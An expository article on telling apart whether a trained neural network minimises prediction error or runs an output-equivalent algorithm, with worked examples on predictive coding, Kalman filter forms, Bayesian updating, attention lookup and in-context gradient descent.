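# Telling whether a trained neural network minimises prediction error or runs another algorithm

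## What it means for a network to minimise prediction error

An artificial neural network is a program that uses many simple units to turn input numbers into output numbers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable factors called weights, adds the results, and passes on the sum, usually after a simple nonlinear step. To train the network, a separate program adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs are close to what the designers want. Often they want a prediction, such as the next word of a text, the next frame of a video, or the next reading of a sensor. The prediction error is the actual value minus the predicted value, so a reading of 10 against a prediction of 20 gives an error of −10. A network that predicts well may compute these errors as it runs and use them to correct itself, or it may run a different algorithm.

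Suppose a network has learned to predict the temperature of a room where the readings were nearly always close to 20 degrees. It might hold an estimate, compare each new reading with it, and move the estimate by half the difference. It might instead take a weighted average of past readings, with a weight of one half on the latest, a quarter on the one before, and so on, without computing a difference. Or it might output 20 whatever the input. All three predict well while the readings stay near 20. If the heating fails and the readings drop to 10, the error-correcting and averaging networks both predict 15, then 12.5, then 11.25. The constant network still predicts 20.

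The algorithm therefore affects how a network behaves on inputs that were not in its training data, though outputs do not always reveal which algorithm it runs. Even the two networks that agree here can give different predictions if one has a limit that training never exposed. Suppose the unit carrying the error cannot register more than 5 degrees, which made no difference while the temperature was steady. The first cold reading then lowers the error-correcting network's prediction only to 17.5, while the averaging network, which has no such unit, still predicts 15.

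### Four claims behind one phrase

"It minimises prediction error" can stand for any of four claims about a trained network:

1. Training lowered a loss (a number that scores how far the outputs lie from the right answers) that measures prediction error.
2. The network computes prediction errors while it runs.
3. The network uses those errors to correct an estimate.
4. The weights came from predictive coding, a procedure in which errors inside the network drive the changes to its weights.

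A network trained on a prediction loss need not compute or reduce prediction errors when it runs. The training program computes the loss by comparing the network's output with the right answer. After training, engineers can freeze the weights and delete that program, and the network will still predict. Training also lowered the loss of the network that always outputs 20, though nothing in that network makes a comparison. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2022), in *Predictive Coding*, note that machine-learning systems usually train against one global loss at the output, whereas in predictive coding every layer computes and reduces its own error. They also count the success of models trained to predict raw data as support for the idea that prediction is a rich enough signal to learn from. That may well be right, but it concerns how networks learn and doesn't show what they compute once trained.

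The other claims can also be true separately. A network can compute an error and use it only to raise an alarm, say when a machine vibrates oddly, without revising any estimate. And a system can use errors to correct its estimates even if predictive coding had no part in setting its weights. One example is the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements, which engineers designed by hand in 1960.

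The word "minimise" is also ambiguous. Millidge and colleagues list three ways in which a brain could reduce its prediction errors: by inferring a better account of the present input, by updating its model of the world, and by acting so that the input comes to match the prediction. For example, a robot could act to make its next camera image very predictable by switching off the lights. In the strict sense, a network minimises prediction error when it computes the error while running and uses it to change an estimate so that the error shrinks. Predictive coding is narrower still, because it also requires that some units carry predictions, others carry errors, and the two exchange signals. *Predictive coding I*, the opening article of a philosophical series on the theory, lists minimising prediction error among the ideas that people often mistake for predictive coding.

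### The Rao and Ballard scheme

The simplest form of error correction, as written in *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry*, is change in estimate = learning rate × prediction error. The error-correcting thermometer network follows this rule with a learning rate of one half. This factor, the fraction of the error added to the estimate, is usually called the gain.

Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built a fuller version in 1999, as a model of the visual cortex. Jiang and Rao (2021), in *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function*, set out its equations. An image I arrives at the bottom. A lower level holds an estimate r₁ of what caused the image (edges, for instance) and predicts the image from it. An upper level holds a more abstract estimate r₂ and predicts r₁. With linear predictions, and without the extra terms that keep estimates and weights small, the scheme looks like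 this:

| | Lower level | Upper level |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | U₁r₁ (of the image) | U₂r₂ (of r₁) |
| Error | e₁ = I − U₁r₁ | e₂ = r₁ − U₂r₂ |
| Update of the estimate | r₁ ← r₁ + k(U₁ᵀe₁/σ₁² − e₂/σ₂²) | r₂ ← r₂ + k U₂ᵀe₂/σ₂² |
| Update of the weights | U₁ ← U₁ + c e₁r₁ᵀ/σ₁² | U₂ ← U₂ + c e₂r₂ᵀ/σ₂² |

U₁ and U₂ are the weights that turn an estimate into a prediction, and the raised T means that the network uses the same weights in reverse to carry an error back up. The errors are divided by the noise variances σ₁² and σ₂², so a noisy source counts for less. The image error e₁ moves r₁ towards a value that predicts the image better, while e₂ moves it towards the upper level's prediction. The upper level has no level above it, so only e₂ changes its estimate.

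All four updates follow from gradient descent (taking small steps downhill) on a single quantity, the sum of the squared errors, each divided by its variance. The steps for the estimates, k, are larger and more frequent than the steps for the weights, c. *Introduction to Predictive Coding Networks for Machine Learning* (Stenlund, 2025) describes the weights as shaping a landscape and the estimates as rolling down it. Inference adjusts the estimates while the weights stay fixed, and learning then changes the weights slightly so that the next inference ends with a lower sum.

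The scheme is easy to follow with single numbers in place of images. Let I = 10, U₁ = 2, U₂ = 1, both variances be 1, k = 0.1, and both estimates start at 0. As Stenlund prescribes, the network computes all errors before changing the estimates.

In the first step, both levels predict 0. The lower level's error is e₁ = 10, and the upper level's prediction matches the lower estimate of 0, so e₂ = 0. The lower estimate becomes 0 + 0.1 × (2 × 10 − 0) = 2, and the upper estimate stays at 0. In the second step, the lower level predicts 4, so e₁ = 6. The upper level still predicts 0, but the lower estimate is now 2, so e₂ = 2. The lower estimate becomes 2 + 0.1 × (2 × 6 − 2) = 3, and the upper estimate becomes 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

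| | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower estimate r₁ | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Upper estimate r₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Image error e₁ | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Upper error e₂ | 0 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Sum of squared errors | 100 | 40 | 23.84 |

The upper error grows while the weighted sum of errors falls. Gradient descent with small enough steps lowers this sum, but individual errors may rise along the way, so a growing error signal alone does not rule out the scheme.

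With c = 0.01, one weight update changes U₁ from 2 to 2 + 0.01 × 4 × 3 = 2.12. The same estimate of 3 then gives a prediction of 6.36, and the image error drops from 4 to 3.64. In the full scheme, the weights change only after the estimates have settled. In this toy example, the estimates would settle at r₁ = r₂ = 5 with no error, so the weights would not change. But an image has far more pixels than the model has causes, so some error normally remains.

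Jiang and Rao point out that when the estimates start at zero, there is no prediction yet, so the first update just multiplies the image by the upward weights, as an ordinary feedforward layer does. In the toy example, r₁ after one step is 0.2 × I. A network trained by predictive coding may therefore correct no errors in use if its users stop it after one step. After two steps, r₁ is 0.3 × I for any image, so the outputs still don't distinguish the network from a single unit with a weight of 0.3, which computes no prediction or error.

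For inputs that change over time, Jiang and Rao add weights V, which the network uses to predict its next state, r̄ = Vr. The network then corrects this prediction to r = r̄ + gain × (I − Ur̄), where the gain also converts the error into the terms of the estimate. With suitably chosen gains, this is the Kalman filter. The thermometer network is the smallest case, with V and U both equal to 1 and a gain of one half. If the gain is zero, the network ignores its input and relies only on its own predictions.

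### Four criteria

Rao and Ballard's scheme has four properties that a network with the same outputs may lack, and each of them gives a test something to look for:

1. The network holds a prediction before it compares the input with it.
2. Some unit, or some direction in the network's activity, carries the signed difference separately from the estimate.
3. That difference drives the change in the estimate.
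4. The change reduces the error.

It is hard to establish that a network predicted an item in advance, because neighbouring items in natural data are correlated, so activity that reflects only the present word will carry some information about the next one. *Language Models*, a commentary in the journal *eLife*, describes work by Schönmann and colleagues on a test that earlier studies had used to argue that the brain predicts upcoming words. Two systems that make no predictions passed the test, and the usual statistical corrections for the dependence between words did not fix the problem.

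Requiring a signed difference also excludes a good deal. Jiang and Rao describe a 2012 experiment by Keller and colleagues in which mice ran on a treadmill while a display moved in step with them and then briefly froze. Of the visual neurons recorded, 13.0% responded mainly to the mismatch, and the response was stronger the faster the mouse was running. An error unit should show this kind of graded response, but a frozen display always means less motion than expected, so the experiment covers only one sign of the error. (Rao and Ballard proposed separate neurons for positive and negative errors, whereas a unit in an artificial network can take negative values.) A strong response to surprise can also arise without subtraction. Lowet and Uchida (2024), in *Predictive coding*, discuss a study which found that apparent prediction errors in the cortex reflected amplification of the unexpected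 input. In the cold room, an amplifying unit would signal the input of 10 more strongly instead of signalling the difference of −10.

Error units need to be distinguished from the units that hold the estimate, because only the error units should fall silent when the input is predictable. The estimate units have to stay active, since the predictions come from them. Jiang and Rao call it a common misconception that predictive coding makes all activity die down in this case.

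The third criterion concerns what drives the change because a network can carry an error signal that nothing downstream uses. The fourth is needed because an error can drive an update that makes the prediction worse. With k = 1 instead of 0.1, for example, the toy network would jump from 0 to 20 in its first step and predict 40, giving an error of −30.

### Goal, algorithm and implementation

Much of the confusion over these claims comes from mixing levels of explanation. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three in 1982. The computational level is what a system does and why, the algorithmic level is the steps it follows, and the implementational level is the physical parts that carry out those steps. For the room thermometer, the computational goal is to predict the next reading with a small average error. Correcting the prediction by half the error and averaging past readings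 are two algorithms for doing this. The implementation is the units and weights that carry out the algorithm.

According to Sprevak's *Predictive coding IV* (2021), a machine that implements an algorithm must have states that correspond to the algorithm's inputs, outputs and intermediate states, and these must change as the algorithm specifies. The two thermometer algorithms have the same inputs and outputs, so only the intermediate states determine which one a machine implements.

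With predictive coding, it is easy to move from a claim at one level to a claim at another. Fink and Zednik, in *Meeting in the Dark Room*, compare it with Bayesian rational analysis, which explains behaviour only at the computational level, as the best response to uncertain evidence. They write that many predictive coding theorists answer questions at all three levels at once. Friston and Parr (2026), in *The phantastic organ*, still present the theory in this ambitious form, as a source of hypotheses about the anatomy and physiology of perception. The ambition is reasonable, but good performance on a prediction task is evidence about the goal, and claims at the other two levels need separate evidence.

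In *With or without you*, Aitchison and Lengyel (2017) distinguish predictive coding from Bayesian inference, which combines prior beliefs with new evidence by the rules of probability. They describe predictive coding as a motif at the level of algorithm and representation that can serve several goals, including Bayesian inference. Another goal is saving bandwidth. Millidge and colleagues recount that early video compression schemes subtracted one frame from the next and sent only the difference, which means they simply predicted that nothing would move.

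A system can also do Bayesian inference without predictive coding. *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* (2024) sorts earlier proposals for how neurons could represent probabilities into three families. In probabilistic population codes, the pattern of firing across many neurons represents a whole distribution. In distributed distributional codes, each neuron carries the average value of some function of the unknown quantity. In sampling codes, the activity at each moment is one guess drawn from the distribution, and the spread of guesses over time represents the uncertainty. None of the three needs a unit that signals the difference between prediction and input. So a network that weighs evidence as probability theory recommends may or may not compute prediction errors.

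### Looking inside a trained network

A network's activations are the numbers its units produce on a given input. A recurrent network reads a series one item at a time and carries some of its activations over to the next step. These form its hidden state, which is its only memory of earlier items. If the network keeps an estimate of the temperature, that estimate must be in the hidden state.

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits text into pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, one part (attention) moves information between positions in the text, and another part transforms what has gathered at each position. Every position has its own running list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list, computes something from it, and adds the result back. The new value is therefore always the old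 value plus something, which is also the form of an error-correcting update. Because the architecture gives every transformer this form, the resemblance doesn't indicate whether the added part is a prediction error.

Researchers have three main tools for finding out what the activations represent. A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen quantity, such as the current estimate or the current error, from the activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct each set of activations from a few features in a large set. Researchers don't choose a quantity in advance, but hope that individual features will have meanings people can recognise. An intervention is a deliberate change to the activations during a run, which tests whether the network uses the information they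 contain. One common kind is ablation, which removes the contribution of a unit or feature to show what goes wrong without it.

In Rao and Ballard's model, the error units responded strongly to a short bar but stopped responding when the bar grew longer, as some cells in the visual cortex do. The proposed explanation was that a long bar activates the upper level, whose prediction then cancels the response. To test this, Rao and Ballard cut the feedback from the upper level, and Jiang and Rao report that the units then kept responding to long bars. Rao and Ballard knew which connections carried the predictions because they had built them in. In a network trained in the ordinary way, researchers have to find candidates for the prediction and the error before they can cut anything.

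## Other algorithms that give the same outputs

To judge a candidate error signal, researchers need to know which other algorithms could produce the network's outputs. Suppose a network reads the numbers 4, 8 and 6 and reports the average so far after each one. It could hold an estimate m and update it to m + (x − m)/t after reading the t-th number x. This is error correction with a gain of 1, then 1/2, then 1/3. Or it could keep a running sum and a count, and report the sum divided by the count.

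| Number read | Error x − m | Gain | New estimate m | Sum | Count | Sum ÷ count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 1/2 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 0 | 1/3 | 6 | 18 | 3 | 6 |

Both rules report 4, 6, 6 (the error-correcting rule starts from m = 0), and they would agree on any other list. But only the error-correcting rule has a variable that takes the values 4, 4 and 0. The totalling rule never subtracts, and it ends with a total of 18 and a count of 3.

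### One update written two ways

Even a network that stores the estimate itself need not compute an error. With h for the old estimate, x for the observation and K for the gain,

h + K(x − h) = (1 − K)h + Kx

In the identity h + K(x − h) = (1 − K)h + Kx, the left side scales the difference between the input x and the estimate h and adds it to the estimate, while the right side takes a weighted average of the two. *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering* (2017) uses both forms to combine two uncertain estimates, and *State Estimation* (2026) describes the Kalman filter's update as a weighted average of the prediction and the measurement. A single unit can compute the right side by giving a weight of 1 − K to its own previous value and K to the input, in which case no unit represents the difference. So describing a network as computing an error is informative only if the network represents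 x − h separately from the estimate. Representing the estimate alone is known as direct variable coding.

Subtracting h from the new estimate gives

h_new − h = K(x − h)

The change in the estimate is therefore proportional to the error, however the network computes the estimate. In the cold room, the thermometer network's prediction went from 20 to 15, 12.5 and 11.25, changing by −5, −2.5 and −1.25. The errors were −10, −5 and −2.5. A researcher who subtracts each hidden state from the next will find exactly half the error at each step, even though the network only takes averages. The same holds when the estimate is a list of numbers and K is a matrix. In the totalling rule, the stored sum changes by x, but the average the network outputs still changes in proportion to the error.

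If any quantity proportional to the error counted as an error signal, every filter of this kind would pass the test. Sprevak discusses a related worry that predictive coding's claims about the brain's algorithms could become "immunised" against contrary evidence.

The two forms behave differently when damaged. Suppose damage raises the averaging network's input weight from 0.5 to 0.6 and leaves its other weight at 0.5. With steady readings of 20, its prediction climbs to 24, because 0.5 × 24 + 0.6 × 20 = 24. If the error-correcting network's gain rises from 0.5 to 0.6, its prediction still settles at 20, because the error there is zero.

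It is less obvious where in a network to look for a separate error. *Predictive Coding with Spiking Neural Networks* (N'dri, Gebhardt and colleagues, 2024) surveys models whose units send brief pulses, as neurons do. Some of these models have dedicated error neurons. Others represent the error as a neuron's membrane potential, the internal voltage that builds up before a pulse. In still others the error is only implicit, for instance in the competition between excitatory and inhibitory inputs. The survey leaves out networks that predict the future without encoding errors. These networks select features that help prediction rather than features that were surprising. In an artificial network, the nearest thing to a membrane potential is a unit's summed input before the nonlinear step, so a researcher who records only the units' outputs could miss an error there.

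Timing is also a weak clue. A burst of activity when a stimulus appears, followed by a decline, could be an error that the network soon corrects, but *Bridging physiological and perceptual views of autism* points out that direct variable coding also produces strong responses at onset.

### The Kalman filter with and without errors

So far the gain has been fixed in advance. A Kalman filter calculates it from two variances, P for the uncertainty of its own prediction and R for the noise in the reading. Engineers call the prediction error the innovation, and in innovation form one step is:

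- innovation = x − h
- K = P/(P + R)
- h ← h + K × innovation
- P ← (1 − K)P

If the filter predicts 20 with P = 4 and reads 10 with R = 1, the gain is 0.8. The innovation of −10 moves the estimate to 12, and P drops to 0.8. For a state made of several numbers, *From Gradients to Riccati Geometry* (Kiruluta, 2026) gives the gain as K = PHᵀ(HPHᵀ + R)⁻¹, where H converts the state into a predicted observation.

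The information form works with precision, which is one divided by the variance. It stores the precision v = 1/P and the estimate multiplied by that precision, s = vh. A reading with precision w = 1/R then changes them as follows:

- s ← s + wx
- v ← v + w
- estimate = s/v

In the same example, s starts at 5 and v at 0.25. The reading raises them to 15 and 1.25, and 15/1.25 is again 12. The step uses only additions and one division. If every reading has a precision of 1 and the filter starts with no information, s is the sum of the readings and v is the number of readings, so the totalling rule is a small Kalman filter. With the same settings, the gain in innovation form is 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on, so the innovation form is the error-correcting rule.

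If the temperature can also drift, the filter's uncertainty has to grow between readings. When the drift has variance q, the innovation form adds q to P, and the information form divides both s and v by 1 + qv. With a reading precision of 1 and q = 0.5, v settles at 2 after each reading. From then on, the information form halves s, adds the new reading, and outputs s/2. Steady readings of 20 give s = 40. When the readings drop to 10, s goes to 30, 25 and 22.5, so the outputs are 15, 12.5 and 11.25. These outputs exactly match the thermometer network's predictions, although the information form never compares a reading with a prediction.

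A network can therefore run an exact Kalman filter without an error variable. *Kalman Linear Attention* (Shaj, Barker and colleagues, 2026) uses the information form in a layer for language models because its updates can be grouped, which lets a computer process many tokens in parallel. The usual filter processes them in order. On a task that required tracking a long series of rearrangements, one or two of these layers were enough, while linear recurrent layers and attention needed more layers as the series grew.

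Matching a Kalman filter's accuracy doesn't narrow down the algorithm much either. In *Model-Free Neural Filtering*, Liu, Walker and Jain (2026) trained six kinds of network, each with about 100,000 weights, to estimate a simulated system's state directly from a history of noisy observations. On the chaotic Lorenz 96 system, the Mamba-2 network had a typical error of 0.052, against 0.048 for the best classical filter. On a simulated drone, a Kalman-type filter that had the correct equations did far better, with an error of 0.287 against 5.702. Liu and colleagues attribute the success of Mamba networks to the way they recursively update a hidden state, as a classical filter does. That is plausible, but both forms of the Kalman filter update a state recursively, so the resemblance doesn't show which form a network uses. The comparison also covers only accuracy, stability, robustness and speed,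 none of which shows whether a network carries innovations.

### Weighing a fixed set of hypotheses

A network could also keep a probability for each of a few hypotheses and update them by Bayes' rule:

new probability ∝ old probability × probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true

The network then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For example, it might start with a probability of 0.9 that the heating works and the room is at 20, and 0.1 that the heating has failed and the room is at 10. Suppose a cold reading has a probability of 0.1 if the heating works and 0.8 if it has failed. After one cold reading, the two products are 0.09 and 0.08, so the probability of failure is 0.08/0.17, or 0.47. After a second, it is 0.88. The average temperature, weighted by these probabilities, drops from 19 to 15.3 and then to 11.2. On a graph, this would look much like the output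 of the error-correcting thermometer.

The internal variables are quite different, though. The update is again an addition when written in logarithms, with each cold reading adding log 8 to the log-odds of failure because cold readings are eight times as likely when the heating has failed. A reading of 30 would make the outputs differ, because the error-correcting network would move from 20 to 25, whereas an average of 10 and 20 can never exceed 20.

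Some models combine a Bayesian form of belief with transmitting only what is new. N'dri and colleagues describe Sophie Denève's model of a spiking neuron, which tracks the log-odds of a hidden cause and should fire only when a spike would convey something that its earlier spikes had not.

### Inference in a single pass

Predictive coding needs repeated steps to settle on an estimate. *Hybrid predictive coding* gives a single-level version in which a fixed prior expectation replaces the upper level's prediction. In an example with data of 10, a prior expectation of 20 and variances of 1, the estimate predicts the data directly. With a step size of 0.1, an estimate that starts at 20 moves to 19, 18.2, 17.56 and so on towards 15, midway between the data and the prior expectation.

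A single feedforward unit that computes 0.5x + 10 gives 15 immediately. It also gives the settled answer for every other x, without computing predictions, errors or intermediate estimates. When the relation between causes and data is nonlinear, a deeper feedforward network can learn to approximate the settled answers on inputs like those it trained on.

The two networks give different outputs when the expectation changes. If it drops from 20 to 16, an iterative network that receives the new expectation settles at 13. The feedforward unit still gives 15, because its constant of 10 is half of the old expectation. (A feedforward network that takes the expectation as a second input would also give 13.) Running time also distinguishes them, because the iterative network improves its answer over several steps on the same input, while the feedforward unit computes its answer in a single pass.

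### Responses that fade with repetition

Error units should respond less as an input becomes predictable. Adaptation is a simpler mechanism with the same effect, in which a unit that has just been active responds less for a while. Suppose a unit's response is its input multiplied by its available strength, which starts at 1 and halves after each response. An input of 10, shown three times, produces responses of 10, 5 and 2.5. An error unit gives the same responses if its prediction starts at 0 and moves halfway to the input after each showing, because its predictions are then 0, 5 and 7.5 and its errors are 10, 5 and 2.5. A new input that drives rested units would produce a full response of 10 under either account.

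Homann, Berry and colleagues (2018), in *Predictive computations in the primary visual cortex*, recorded 150 to 250 neurons at a time in awake mice while showing repeated sequences of images. About 98% of the neurons responded much less after a few repeats, then responded briefly when a frame violated the sequence. Predictive coding would produce this pattern, but so would fatigue if the violating frame drives neurons that have been quiet. *Perception of the difference between past and present stimulus* leaves open whether such reductions come from computing how likely a repeat is or from local adaptation.

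A better test uses a sequence for which the two accounts predict different responses, such as A, B, A, B, A, A. The final A is unexpected, so an error unit for A should respond strongly, but a fatigued unit for A should respond weakly because it has just fired.

Another method keeps the stimulus the same and changes only how expected it is. *Intrinsic timing, not temporal prediction, underlies ramping dynamics* compared sessions where stimuli usually came 1.5 seconds apart, with occasional intervals of 0.5 or 2.5 seconds, to sessions where intervals varied evenly between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds, which made the short and long intervals unsurprising. Cortical responses to these intervals were indistinguishable between the two kinds of session, which is evidence against the responses signalling timing errors. However, the animals had no task that depended on the timing, so the result may not extend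 to situations where predicting it would help.

Ordinary artificial units do not respond less after repeated activation, but a recurrent network can learn to suppress units that were recently active. If it does this by subtracting a running average of past input from the current input, the result is a prediction error, where the prediction is that the input will not change.

### Looking up earlier matches

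Attention in a transformer can produce predictions from stored examples. At each position, the network compares a query (a list of numbers describing what to look for) with a key at every earlier position. It converts the match scores into weights w₁, w₂, … that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … of the values v₁, v₂, … stored at those positions. Shaj and colleagues call this selection exemplar-based because the network keeps every past key and value instead of compressing them into a fixed-size state.

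If all the match scores are equal, attention over 4, 8 and 6 gives each number a weight of 1/3 and outputs 6. Its outputs after each number are 4, 6 and 6, so attention is a third way to do the opening example, without computing an error or keeping a running sum.

With unequal scores, the network can copy what followed earlier occurrences of a number. After 4, 8, 6, 4, 8, 6, 4, it can find the earlier 4s and predict 8, whereas the error-correcting rule for the average would give 40/7, or about 5.7. A prediction of 8 does not prove lookup, because an error-correcting network could keep a separate estimate of what follows each number. But if the earlier items become inaccessible, lookup fails immediately, while a network that has already used them to update its estimates can keep predicting. Lookup is also an alternative to explanations in which the network fits a rule to the examples in a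 prompt, such as by gradient descent or ridge regression.

### Refinement from layer to layer

Each transformer layer adds an update to the residual stream, h ← h + g(h), where g is whatever the layer computes. Suppose a researcher reads a next-word prediction from every layer and finds that later layers do better. The researcher calculates the error using the correct next word. The network has not received that word yet, so no layer can compare anything with it, and it would be misleading to describe the improvement as the network reducing its prediction error.

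The layers may simply be adding detail. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", one layer might add that a place name should follow, and a later one might add information that favours Paris. Both additions improve the prediction, but neither is a prediction error (an observed value minus a predicted one).

A layer could still correct its estimate against evidence that the network does have, such as the earlier words. Long, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) interpret the transformer this way in *Precision Tracked Transformer via Kalman Filtering, Kriging and Process Noise*. On their account, attention makes an observation e by averaging values from other positions, and adding e to the residual stream is a Kalman update with a gain of 1. But they write the update as h + Ke, where h is the current estimate and K is the gain, while the standard filter uses h + K(e − h). If h is 20 and attention estimates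 the same quantity as 15, a Kalman update with a gain of 1 gives 15, but the residual stream gives 35. The two agree only if attention outputs the difference, −5. Long and colleagues describe e in one place as an estimate of the state and in another as the innovation, which is this difference.

A trained layer might learn to output the difference, since attention can include the current position's own value with a negative sign. The experiments don't test for this. In them, adding precision-tracking to transformers improved performance, most of all for new users and rare items in recommendation systems, which is evidence that tracking reliability is useful.

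### Anderson's argument about representation and process

Some of these rival algorithms hold the same information in different formats and process it differently to compensate. The psychologist John Anderson worked out how general this is during a dispute over whether people store mental images as picture-like arrays or as abstract statements. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978), he argued that behaviour alone could not settle the dispute.

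Anderson divides a theory into an encoding E, which turns a stimulus into an internal representation, a transformation T, which turns one representation into another, and a decoding D, which turns a representation into a response. Let f translate every representation into a new format, one to one, with an inverse f⁻¹ that a machine can compute. A rival theory then uses

E* = f·E, T* = f·T·f⁻¹, D* = D·f⁻¹

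where the operation on the right comes first. T* translates a representation back into the old format, carries out the original step, and translates the result into the new one. The responses are identical. Since the two theories go through matching steps, the rival can reproduce reaction times as well, provided that its steps are fast enough. Anderson's example is a task in which people judge whether a rotated letter is normal or mirror-reversed. One theory turns an array of dots by small angles, and the other holds a list of statements about the letter's lines and changes the stated angle by the same small amounts.

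The argument applies directly to the averages at the start of this section. The error-correcting rule stores an estimate m and a count n, and multiplying the two gives the sum S. To imitate the rule in the other format, T* recovers the estimate as S/n, corrects it, and multiplies by the new count:

(n + 1) × [S/n + (x − S/n)/(n + 1)] = S + x

The error cancels out, leaving only the addition. Anderson notes that such simplifications are common: the guaranteed method is roundabout, but in practice there is usually a simpler process with the same effect.

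Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that an invertible translation need not exist between rival theories, and that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. This is right for some of the cases above. Attention holds 4, 8 and 6 separately, but no calculation can recover the 8 from an average of 6 and a count of 3. A network that uses lookup could therefore report the highest number if asked afterwards, unlike one that kept only the average. But an invertible translation does exist between the estimate and the sum, so Anderson's argument holds for that pair.

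The main reply is to find both the representation and the process. Anderson himself quotes the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who held that the proper subject of analysis is the pair, and Anderson allowed that decisive physiological data could settle what behaviour cannot. Parsimony and efficiency might also narrow the choice. With a trained network, researchers can inspect every activation and weight, which nobody could do with a person in 1978, although formal non-uniqueness results limit what even full access can settle. To establish error correction, they would have to find both a direction that matches x − h and the step that adds a fraction of it to the estimate. The variables to look for depend on the algorithm:

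| Algorithm | Rule | Internal variables it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Error correction | h ← h + K(x − h) | An estimate, and the signed difference x − h carried separately |
| Direct weighted average | h ← (1 − K)h + Kx | An estimate |
| Sum and count | S ← S + x, n ← n + 1 | A running sum and a count |
| Kalman filter, innovation form | h ← h + K(x − h), with K = P/(P + R) | An estimate, its variance and the innovation |
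| Kalman filter, information form | s ← s + wx, v ← v + w | A precision and a precision-weighted estimate |
| Bayesian updating over hypotheses | new probability ∝ old probability × likelihood | A probability, or log-odds, for each hypothesis |
| One-pass inference | h = f(x) | The answer, with no earlier estimate |
| Adaptation | response = available strength × input | A trace of the unit's own recent activity |
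| Lookup | w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … | Stored past items and their match scores |
| Refinement across layers | h ← h + g(h) | A partial answer that later layers extend |

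## Comparing outputs: networks that learn from examples in the prompt

Two algorithms that give the same predictions on ordinary inputs may give different predictions on unusual ones. In the cold room, for example, error correction and weighing two hypotheses give different predictions after a reading of 30. In an output test, researchers look for inputs like this, work out what each candidate algorithm would predict, and compare those predictions with the network's. They don't need access to the network's activations or weights. The test can rule out candidates, but it can't distinguish between two that give the same predictions on every input, such as the innovation and information forms of the Kalman filter.

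Much work of this kind concerns in-context learning, in which a network gets better at a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. A typical prompt gives a transformer a few pairs (x, y) and then a query, an x without its y. The rule that links x to y changes from prompt to prompt, so the network has to work it out from the pairs. One proposal is that the network fits a small model to the examples by gradient descent as it runs. Whether this is prediction-error minimisation in the strict sense depends on how many steps the network takes.

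### One step from zero

Suppose the rule is y = wx, with w unknown. For N examples, half the mean squared error is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

and one step of gradient descent with step size η changes w by

Δw = (η/N) Σ (yᵢ − wxᵢ)xᵢ

The term in brackets is the prediction error for example i, or its residual. If w starts at zero, every prediction is zero and the residual is just yᵢ. After one step, the prediction for a query x_q is therefore

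ŷ = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x_q)

Attention can compute this sum with x_q as the query, xᵢ as the keys and yᵢ as the values. Linear attention omits the softmax, which would make the match scores add up to 1. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives weights with which a single linear-attention layer carries out exactly one step of gradient descent.

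A layer that performs one step of gradient descent from w = 0 thus multiplies each y by a match score and adds up the results. Gradient descent only starts subtracting predictions in the second step, when w is no longer zero.

For example, suppose the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query is 3 and the step size is 0.2. The first step gives a prediction of 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3, so w = 1. The residuals are now 2 − 1 = 1 and 4 − 2 = 2, so the second step adds 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5 and the prediction rises to 4.5. With further steps, the prediction approaches 6, the least-squares answer, where w = 2 and the squared error is zero.

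In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, each layer applies the same update to the examples as to the query. The value at the first example's position starts at 2, then falls to 1 after one layer and 0.5 after two. The value at the second example's position falls from 4 to 2 to 1. These values are the residuals, so a deep network that followed the construction would contain error units at known positions.

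*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) builds a gradient step differently. Its transformer writes w into its activations, computes the prediction w · x, subtracts y, and multiplies the difference by x. It subtracts y even in the first step, so "one step of gradient descent" can describe a network whether or not it explicitly compares its prediction with y.

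Even two steps don't require residuals. Let s be the average of xy, which is 5 here, and c the average of x², which is 2.5. Two steps from zero give

w = ηs(2 − ηc) = 0.2 × 5 × 1.5 = 1.5

A network could compute the two averages, apply this formula, and produce the same output as two-step gradient descent on every prompt. As with the running average, comparing outputs can't distinguish the two methods.

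### Prompts on which the candidates disagree

Other candidates are easier to tell apart. Ridge regression minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty λw², which pulls w towards zero. A network could also correct w after each example by adding 0.2(y − wx)x, or copy the y of the example nearest to the query. The table shows what each method predicts for the original prompt, and for one with every x doubled and the y values still 2 and 4.

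| Candidate | x = 1, 2; query 3 | x = 2, 4; query 6 |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 3 | 12 |
| Two gradient steps | 4.5 | 0 |
| One correction per example | 5.04 | 8.64 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 5 | 3 | 4.8 |
| Least squares | 6 | 6 |
| Copying the nearest example | 4 | 4 |

One gradient step and ridge regression both predict 3 on the original prompt, but their predictions differ when the inputs are doubled. The one-step prediction quadruples because it multiplies an example's x by the query's x, both of which have doubled. Two-step gradient descent overshoots, taking w from 0 to 2 and back to 0. Least squares halves w, so its prediction doesn't change. Doubling the y values instead would be far less useful, because every prediction in the table would double.

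Ill-conditioned data, in which some features vary much more than others, are hard for gradient descent but not for least squares. Suppose one feature has a mean square of 1, another has a mean square of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated. With a step size of 1, gradient descent brings the first weight to its correct value in one step. The second weight covers only 1% of its remaining distance at each step, so after 100 steps it has covered about 63% of the original distance. A step size above 2 would speed up the second weight but make the first one diverge.

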